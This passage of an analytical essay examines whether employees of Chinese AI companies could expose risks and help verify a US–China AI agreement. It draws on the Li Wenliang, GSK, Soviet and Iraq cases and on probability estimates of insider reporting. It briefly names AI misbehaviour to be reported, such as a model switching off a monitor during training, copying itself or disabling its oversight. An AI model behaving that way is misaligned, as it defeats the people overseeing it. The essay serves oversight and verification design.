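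Company leaders have become more outspoken since then. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) covers warnings about AI from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reports that leaders of Chinese labs were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

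So the danger of AI is not a taboo subject. A chairman can say that AI in general may become dangerous, and this even makes the company look responsible. But there is still no public example of an evaluator saying that a model about to be released failed a test.

### Li Wenliang and the two official verdicts

The best-documented Chinese case of a warning from inside an organisation comes from a hospital. In late December 2019, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital saw patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December, Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department, received a laboratory report that mentioned the SARS coronavirus. She circled the words in red and sent a photo to another doctor. The photo soon reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital.

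That evening Li told a private WeChat group of former classmates that seven people from a seafood market had SARS, then corrected this to a coronavirus whose type was still unclear. Li asked the group to warn their families but not to share the message further. Within hours, screenshots showing Li's name had spread across the Chinese internet.

On 1 January 2020 the police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak. Two days later, under the rumour law of the time, they made Li sign a letter reprimanding him for making untrue statements. The hospital's disciplinary officials also rebuked Ai. Li went back to work, caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February.

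By then the official view had begun to change. On 28 January an article on the Supreme People's Court's social media account argued that people might have been better off if they had believed the "rumour" and started wearing masks. After Li's death caused widespread public grief and anger, the National Supervisory Commission, the state's top anti-corruption body, sent investigators to Wuhan. They reported on 19 March that the reprimand was improper and the police had not followed correct procedure. The Wuhan police withdrew the letter the same day, apologised to the family and disciplined two officers. In April the provincial government named Li a martyr, one of the state's highest honours.

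The reversal took 11 weeks, and an AI engineer would not find it very reassuring, because it came only after Li had died and a pandemic had shown his warning to be roughly right. If he had given the same warning about an outbreak that doctors then contained, there might never have been a second investigation. An engineer who warns about a dangerous model faces the same difficulty, because if the developer fixes the model in time, nothing happens to prove the engineer right.

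### The GSK emails

Sales staff at the Chinese branch of the British drug company GSK knew that the branch was bribing doctors and hospitals to prescribe its products. In early 2013 an anonymous person with detailed inside knowledge emailed allegations of the bribery to GSK's leadership and sent similar messages to Chinese authorities at about the same time.

GSK investigated and said it had found no evidence of the bribery. In March, senior managers also received a secretly filmed sex video of the head of the China business. GSK then hired Peter Humphrey, a British investigator in Shanghai, and his wife and business partner, Yu Yingzeng. Their work included a background check on a former employee whom GSK suspected of being behind the emails. The former employee denied involvement.

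Chinese police were more receptive than the company. In July 2013 they announced that GSK had used travel agencies to channel money for bribes. A court in Changsha convicted the company in September 2014 and fined it 3 billion yuan, then about $490 million. The former head of the China business and four other managers received suspended prison sentences, and GSK apologised.

Police also detained Humphrey and Yu in July 2013. In August 2014, a Shanghai court sentenced Humphrey to two and a half years in prison and Yu to two years for illegally buying Chinese citizens' personal information, such as household registration and travel records. They were released in June 2015. Humphrey has said that GSK misled them about how serious the bribery allegations were.

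The court convicted the couple for how they obtained personal data, and nothing in the verdict protected the person who wrote the emails, so the case does not show that the state protects whistleblowers. No authority has publicly identified the writer, so it is impossible to say whether that person kept their job, received a reward or got into trouble. The case is a fairly strong warning to AI companies against buying travel records to find a leaker.

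### A tip that may earn a reward

Insiders who were rewarded for reporting leave the least public record. Food, drug and work-safety authorities all have reward schemes for insiders, but it is hard to find a case in those fields where the public can see what happened to a confirmed employee from the tip to the payment and afterwards. Confidentiality is probably the main reason.

The closest well-documented substitute is the case of an accounting firm that tampered with its audit papers, which is on the CSRC's September 2026 reward list. People at the firm must have known, but the tip could also have come from a client or a rival who noticed something wrong.

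### Route, official interest or publicity?

These cases differ in so many ways that no comparison can isolate a single cause. They can still rule out a few simple explanations.

| Case | Who first heard it | Official reaction | What happened to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu | Colleagues, then the public | None known | Unknown; the author is anonymous |
| ROME | The public, through a company paper | None known | No known punishment |
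| DeepSeek and Moonshot | The public, through a competitor | An inquiry within 12 days | The competitor is outside China's reach |
| Li Wenliang | A private chat group | A reprimand, then a reversal | Died before the reversal |
| GSK | The company and the authorities | Prosecution and a record fine | Unknown; the author is anonymous |
| Audit papers | The securities regulator | A penalty for the firm | May claim a reward |

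Publicity alone does not seem to make the state act. The Pangu account was much discussed among Chinese developers and the ROME story spread internationally, but no regulator is known to have followed up on either. Publicity mattered far more for Li, because it forced the government to explain a decision that millions of people already thought was wrong.

Official interest fits the pattern better. The police were already campaigning against bribery in medicine when they took up the GSK allegations. The CAC pursued companies whose alleged conduct might have sent Chinese data abroad. In the Log4j case, MIIT punished Alibaba Cloud because the ministry wanted to be told about the flaw. Li's case is the most informative because the verdict on him changed even though his message and the way he shared it did not. Local officials did not want the warning in early January, but by March the central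 government had good reason to side with him. Publicity also grew over those weeks, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the reversal.

The route matters mostly because it determines who can identify the source. Li used a private chat and was easy to find because the screenshots showed a name. The Pangu account and the GSK emails contained riskier material, but they were anonymous, and as far as anyone knows that is why no one was punished for them. The ROME researchers could use their names because their employer was publishing with them. This suggests that an engineer's safest options are the company's approval or real anonymity, which is hard to keep in a small team.

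### Why the known cases can't give a rate

We cannot use six famous cases to estimate, even roughly, how often a Chinese insider who raises a concern gets the problem fixed or gets punished. The way these cases became famous makes them unrepresentative.

Suppose 100 engineers at Chinese AI companies each raised a serious concern last year, and five of those concerns became public. If managers quietly fixed 80 of the other problems and suppressed 15 of the reports, the system would be working rather well. If they fixed only five and suppressed 90, it would be dangerous. News coverage would look the same in either case.

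Internal warnings stay hidden both when they succeed and when the company suppresses them. A company that delays a release after a warning doesn't want to publicize the flaw, and the engineer who raised it is satisfied and has no reason to leak. A company that silences an engineer wants even less attention, and the engineer may be bound by a confidentiality agreement or afraid to speak. Reports to the state also stay hidden. If the MSS or the CAC acted on a private tip about a frontier model, the public would probably see a delayed launch at most.

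The known cases are an unusual sample. Li's became famous because of the pandemic and his death. GSK was a foreign company with shareholders and journalists in London asking questions. The ROME paper had been public for weeks before one reader's post made it news, so other Chinese technical reports could easily contain similar passages that nobody has pointed out. We found no employee who has warned publicly about a frontier risk. Staff may have seen nothing alarming enough, managers may have listened to them, censors may have deleted their posts, or they may have decided that speaking out wasn't worth the risk.

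Better numbers would have to come from the people who receive the reports. The CAC could publish how many reports about AI came from company staff and how many led to an inspection. Developers could publish how many safety concerns employees raised before each release, how many the company upheld, and how many of those employees still worked there a year later. Companies could make these figures look better than they are, but an outside auditor could check a sample, and a company that reported no concerns for a frontier model would at least give outsiders a reason to ask why.

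## Could an international AI agreement rely on Chinese insiders?

Chinese insiders could help verify that China was keeping an agreement with the United States to limit frontier AI, but probably only if Beijing changed its laws first. Even then, they would be far better at exposing a company that deceived the Chinese government than at exposing a violation that the government ordered. Each government would also have to interpret silence from the other country's engineers, which could mean that nobody was breaking the agreement or that everyone who knew about a violation was too frightened to report it.

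### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months at a time. Three layers use either features of the chips or devices attached to them. The other three use people and rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret.

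In a whistleblower programme, an employee deliberately tells foreign or international inspectors about a violation, so the employee has to know enough to recognise one. An engineer might spend March training a large model without realising that the company had told the inspectors its chips were idle that month. Baker and colleagues would therefore let staff read their employer's declarations on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both the company's representative and the inspector. The inspector would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to check that the company had given its staff and the inspectors the same declaration.

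The employee also needs a way to speak that the state can't block. Encrypted messages are little use to somebody who works under a camera or whose computer is bugged. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors physically secure an office near the company. The company would have to send the relevant staff there regularly, for visits of equal length, so that a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

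Interviews can work even if nobody wants to talk, because people who are lying may contradict each other. Inspectors need to choose whom they question, and the two sides have to agree on a narrow list of topics so that the company doesn't fear for its trade secrets. Interviews fail if staff have rehearsed a consistent story. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

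National intelligence covers human spies, intercepted messages and hacking. A country can use it without the other side's consent, but only if it has a capable spy agency. Smaller countries would have to trust that the United States and China were watching each other closely. They would also find it hard to check an accusation based on a secret source. International inspectors often depend on such accusations anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

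The number of possible witnesses depends on the violation. Builders, electricity suppliers, chip vendors, accountants and guards could all notice a secret data centre. Far fewer people would know if a manager falsified the test results of a model the company had declared.

### A "high" rating under Chinese conditions

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as "high" and estimate that they would take less than a year. Their whistleblower programme would offer guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance, and inspectors would hold interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. The rating makes sense as a judgement about technology, because these methods have been used before and need no new inventions, but it assumes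 substantial political will.

An asylum guarantee only helps someone who can reach the country offering it. Some of the Chinese researchers who know most about frontier models reportedly need approval to travel, and so do some of their relatives. An engineer could seek refuge in a foreign embassy in Beijing, but would still need the Chinese government's permission to leave the country. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife, Li Shuxian, took refuge in the US embassy in June 1989 and stayed for about a year before China let them leave.

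The record of secret channels in China is worse. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. American investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had named them or Chinese intelligence had broken into the system the CIA used to contact them. A new treaty organisation is unlikely to build a channel that survives Chinese surveillance within a year, given that one of the world's best-funded spy agencies may have failed to build one. The protected office would be much safer, but it can't open without Beijing's permission. Interviews in Singapore or Geneva would probably need that permission too, because of the reported travel controls.

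The rating is therefore about right if Beijing cooperates, but far too optimistic if it doesn't. The method is less circular than it sounds, because a government can sign an agreement sincerely and still have companies that cheat. A developer in Hangzhou that hid a training run from the CAC would be breaking Chinese rules as well as the treaty, so Beijing would have its own reasons to want the run reported. If the leadership had ordered the run, it could also tell staff what to say in the protected office, and block their relatives' travel applications if they said anything else.

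### How likely is at least one report?

Suppose that *n* insiders know about a violation and that each independently reports it with probability *p*. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Insiders who know | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 85 | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
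| 1,254 | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 total contributors in Google's paper on Gemini. Projects of this size look very hard to hide if each person has even a 1 percent chance of speaking up. With 200 insiders, reducing each person's chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the chance of at least one report from 87 to 18 percent. Nobody knows how likely Chinese AI engineers are to speak up, and the few famous cases can't be used to estimate it.

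The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is least realistic in the situation that matters most. If the police detain one engineer for talking to a foreigner, all the others hear about it. Suppose that *p* is 2 percent in a relaxed year and zero during a crackdown, and that the two are equally likely. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of a report from 200 insiders falls from 87 to 49 percent. Adding more insiders can never raise it above 50 percent, because nobody reports during a crackdown. Dependence can also encourage people, since a second witness may find it easier to confirm a colleague's story, but this requires someone to report first.

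A violator can also reduce *n*, the number of insiders. Baker and colleagues accept that a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team could defeat all the checks that rely on people. With ten insiders, each would need about a 21 percent chance of reporting for there to be a 90 percent chance that at least one did, and a security service would choose people far less likely to report than that. They also warn that AI will reduce the number of staff a project needs, which is a larger problem now that models write most of the leading labs' code. They suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. Somebody could remove that behaviour, but would then become another potential witness.

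The possibility of false reports makes a report weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company is cheating. Each of its 200 relevant staff has a 1 percent chance of reporting cheating if it is happening, and a 0.1 percent chance of making a false report if it isn't. If at least one report arrives, the chance that the company is cheating rises to only about 35 percent. This is enough to justify an inspection but not to accuse a nuclear power of breaking a treaty. Rewards and asylum encourage both true and false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that somebody can independently confirm.

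The same arithmetic applies to silence. If there are no false reports and *p* is 1 percent, hearing nothing from 200 insiders lowers the estimated probability of cheating from 10 percent to about 1.5 percent. If *p* is 0.1 percent, the estimate falls only to about 8 percent, so an American official would learn almost nothing from Chinese engineers' silence.

### Citizen reporting in arms control

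The idea of asking citizens to report on their own governments is almost as old as nuclear arms control. In 1958 Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament*, which proposed "inspection by the people". Citizens would tell international inspectors about secret weapons work in their own countries. The book included an opinion poll on whether people would do this, but the poll covered only non-communist countries and so excluded the citizens whose reports Washington would have wanted most. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea in the 1990s and wanted treaties to make such reporting a legal right and duty. No major nuclear treaty has adopted the idea, so nobody knows how well it would work.

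### The Soviet biological weapons defectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it but was already expanding a huge weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

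Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to come forward. He defected to Britain during a business trip to France in October 1989 and revealed that the Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than Western agencies had thought and included work on plague. By then, the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme's full scale.

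Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, though many of them probably didn't know its real purpose. If only 2,000 knew, and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of telling the West, there should have been about two disclosures every year. Even though some disclosures may still be secret, *p* was probably far below the lowest figure in the table. Chinese AI engineers today have much more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists had, so their *p* should be higher. But Pasechnik, the head of a secret institute, could defect only because Moscow let him travel to Paris, and China reportedly requires people in much the same position to get approval before they travel.

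### Interviews in Iraq

For four years after the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors questioned Iraqi scientists, usually with officials present, while Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. Iraq admitted to the programme in July 1995, only after the inspectors had traced large imports of growth medium, used to culture bacteria, that no civilian purpose could explain. It admitted to filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon and was killed within days.

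The inspectors who returned in 2002 had much stronger rights. Security Council Resolution 1441 let them interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and take interviewees' families abroad too. This is close to what Scher and Thiergart propose. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, said that by 7 March 2003 they had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted on the UN's terms. The invasion began two weeks later, before they had interviewed anyone abroad.

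The invaders found no stockpiles, so the scientists who had said there were none were telling the truth. But their denials had convinced few people, because most assumed the scientists were afraid to say anything else. An Iraqi seeking asylum in Germany, code-named "Curveball", was far more persuasive. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used his story to argue for war. He later admitted inventing it. A programme that offers asylum to Chinese engineers would have to expect that someone would eventually invent a story too.

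### The case for using insiders anyway

Supporters see insiders as a cheap and quick additional check. An interview requires only a room and an interpreter, whereas a strong system of off-chip sensors could require millions of devices. Insiders can also protect the technical checks, because a government that wanted to tamper with the chips would need engineers, who could report it. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so inspectors could plausibly give many of the leading ones a chance to speak.

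*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than humans, includes protection for whistleblowers. According to its notes, people working on a secret project may fear the technology themselves, and the mere possibility of a report deters violations. This is a good argument about companies, since a manager might well hesitate at an 18 percent chance of losing the business and going to prison. But a government that thought its survival depended on winning an AI race would probably accept those odds.

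### Three objections

Critics can point out that insiders at American companies would be much more likely to disclose evidence than those at Chinese ones. If each insider's chance of exposing a violation, *p*, is 1 percent in California and 0.1 percent in Hangzhou, 200 insiders would have an 87 percent chance of exposing an American violation and an 18 percent chance of exposing a Chinese one. American staff can go to lawyers and newspapers and have some legal protection, and Beijing can read what the newspapers publish. An agreement that relied on insiders would therefore constrain the United States more than China.

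American AI companies do leak more than Chinese ones, but the difference is easy to overstate, since hundreds of OpenAI employees apparently kept quiet for years about the company's exit agreements. The difference would also exist without a treaty, because American companies will leak regardless of what the two governments sign. It is a strong reason not to make insiders the main check on China, though it hardly justifies refusing their help.

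Beijing would probably also treat a foreign reporting channel as espionage, which Chinese law already allows. China has objected to human sources in arms control before. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it accepted the treaty's verification measures but firmly opposed countries abusing them, including by using espionage or human intelligence to infringe China's sovereignty. This is probably the clearest official Chinese statement on the subject, although it is 30 years old and concerns nuclear tests.

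Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An office near Alibaba's headquarters where engineers regularly met foreigners in private would be an excellent place to recruit spies, whatever its official purpose.

The objection I find hardest to answer is the danger to the sources.

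A foreign government that encourages a Chinese engineer to speak gets the information, while the engineer bears nearly all the risk. Sending every employee to the same office helps hide who spoke, but this works less well if only five people knew what was disclosed.

### A legal exemption in the treaty

An agreement could require China to pass a statute that exempts certain reports from its secrecy laws. The exemption would have to cover the offence of supplying intelligence abroad, the rules on trade secrets and the Counter-Espionage Law, because otherwise a prosecutor could pick another charge.

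Beijing would be more likely to accept a narrow exemption. The exemption could name one recipient and list the permitted facts, such as whether a training run took place, roughly how many chips it used and whether the company's declaration was true. It would not cover model weights, code or training data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides also agree on what inspectors may ask, so that staff could tell their company if inspectors were trying to obtain secrets.

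Staff would still have to trust the exemption, and a new paragraph in a statute won't persuade them by itself. The treaty could help by requiring China to notify the other parties whenever it detains an employee who has taken part or bars one from travelling, and to explain why. China could still give a false explanation, but the other parties would at least learn of each case.

### A Chinese channel with a duty to share

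Engineers could instead report to a Chinese office, which would have to pass the essential facts to the other parties within a fixed time. No engineer would need to speak to a foreigner, so the espionage problem would largely disappear. SAMR's trade-secret regulations already excuse many disclosures to state bodies.

The weakness is that Chinese officials would decide what to forward. The agreement could make it harder to lose a report, for example by requiring the office to give each person who files one a numbered receipt and to publish a hash of every report on the day it arrives. Foreign inspectors could use the hashes to count the reports, ask about any that the office hadn't resolved, and check later that nobody had altered the text, though the hashes wouldn't reveal what the reports said. None of this would help if the leadership had ordered the violation and the office refused to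 register the report.

This option would probably catch the most cases with the least political difficulty, because it deals with companies that hide things from Beijing. It would also give Chinese regulators a dedicated channel for AI staff to report dangers, which they currently lack.

### Joint incident reporting

Governments could also exchange incident reports that companies have to file, which doesn't need any employee to take a risk. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline and quotes both governments' announcements, neither of which defines an incident.

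The channel's usefulness will depend on how the two governments define an incident. China's domestic incident rules mostly cover harm that has already happened to networks and data. If the governments adopted the same approach, they would tell each other about stolen model weights but not about a model that had switched off a monitor during training. They could add a short list of warning signs, such as a model copying itself or disabling its oversight, and require notice even if no damage followed. The channel would still depend on managers reporting honestly, so staff reports would remain the best way to discover what managers had left out.

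### Checks that need no informant

A government that doubts all of these channels can check the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech approach: inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. More advanced devices could intercept the data chips exchange, or measure the chips' power use and compare it with the work the company declared. Inspectors could also rerun a small part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust.

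These checks apply equally to companies in Hangzhou and San Francisco, and they don't put any engineer in danger. But most of the technical ones aren't ready, and Scher and Thiergart expect many to need years of research. They also warn that more efficient algorithms and training spread over many small sites could make violations harder to find. Counting chips is possible now but requires access that China's supply-chain rules may restrict.

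Chip checks can show that a company used far more computing power than it declared, but not that a manager ignored an evaluator's warning. A sensible agreement would use chip checks to verify limits on computing power and insiders' reports for questions about honesty, where even a modest chance of a report is useful.

### The Manchester Compact and OpenAI's limits

Two proposals from 30 November 2026 would both create something to verify. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

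- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of the four guardrails mentions employees, but the ones on incidents and independent experts could include them, since an expert who can interview the evaluation team will learn more than one who only reads the company's report. The British AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

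The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity is easy to game.

A limit on capabilities depends on insiders more than a limit on chips does. The model that breaks it would probably be an internal one that outsiders can't test, and cameras in a data centre can't measure a model's perplexity. A few evaluators would know the true score, so the problem is similar to that of the altered risk rating. Inspectors could reduce it by running the test themselves, but only the company's staff could tell them if it had withheld its best model.

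### Where the US and China stand

Both proposals need the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, to take part. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) makes this point about Burnham's plan. Neither government has yet agreed to inspections of any kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. The two governments also announced a dialogue on AI risks, with another exchange due by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

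The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement, but without an official text the report is weak evidence. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even that promise would be very hard to verify without an insider in the armed forces.

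Relations could easily get worse. Washington tightened its controls on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that this could strain the détente. Chip controls also affect verification directly, because a Chinese company that trains on smuggled chips has a strong reason to keep inspectors from counting them.

Chinese officials have recently said a lot about AI diplomacy but hardly anything about verification. In Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson asked all parties to respect countries' digital sovereignty, which suggests that China might resist outside interviews with engineers at its AI companies. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), another spokesperson responded to American AI executives' call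 in September for a slowdown by saying that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper governance. After the summit the ministry was more open, saying that the two sides could exchange views more deeply "to seek consensus" as AI advances (People's Daily Online's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In 2024, Andrew Yao and other participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety signed a statement in Venice calling for research into how states could verify each other's safety claims. China has also long hosted inspectors, accepting hundreds of visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those inspectors mostly examine plants and records, and Beijing evidently accepts this more readily than it would private conversations with its citizens.

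The British institute could test how far that reluctance goes by adding a rule to its draft standards allowing a developer's staff to speak to the independent experts without a manager in the room. China could agree to this without letting foreigners open an office in Hangzhou, because the experts could be Chinese.
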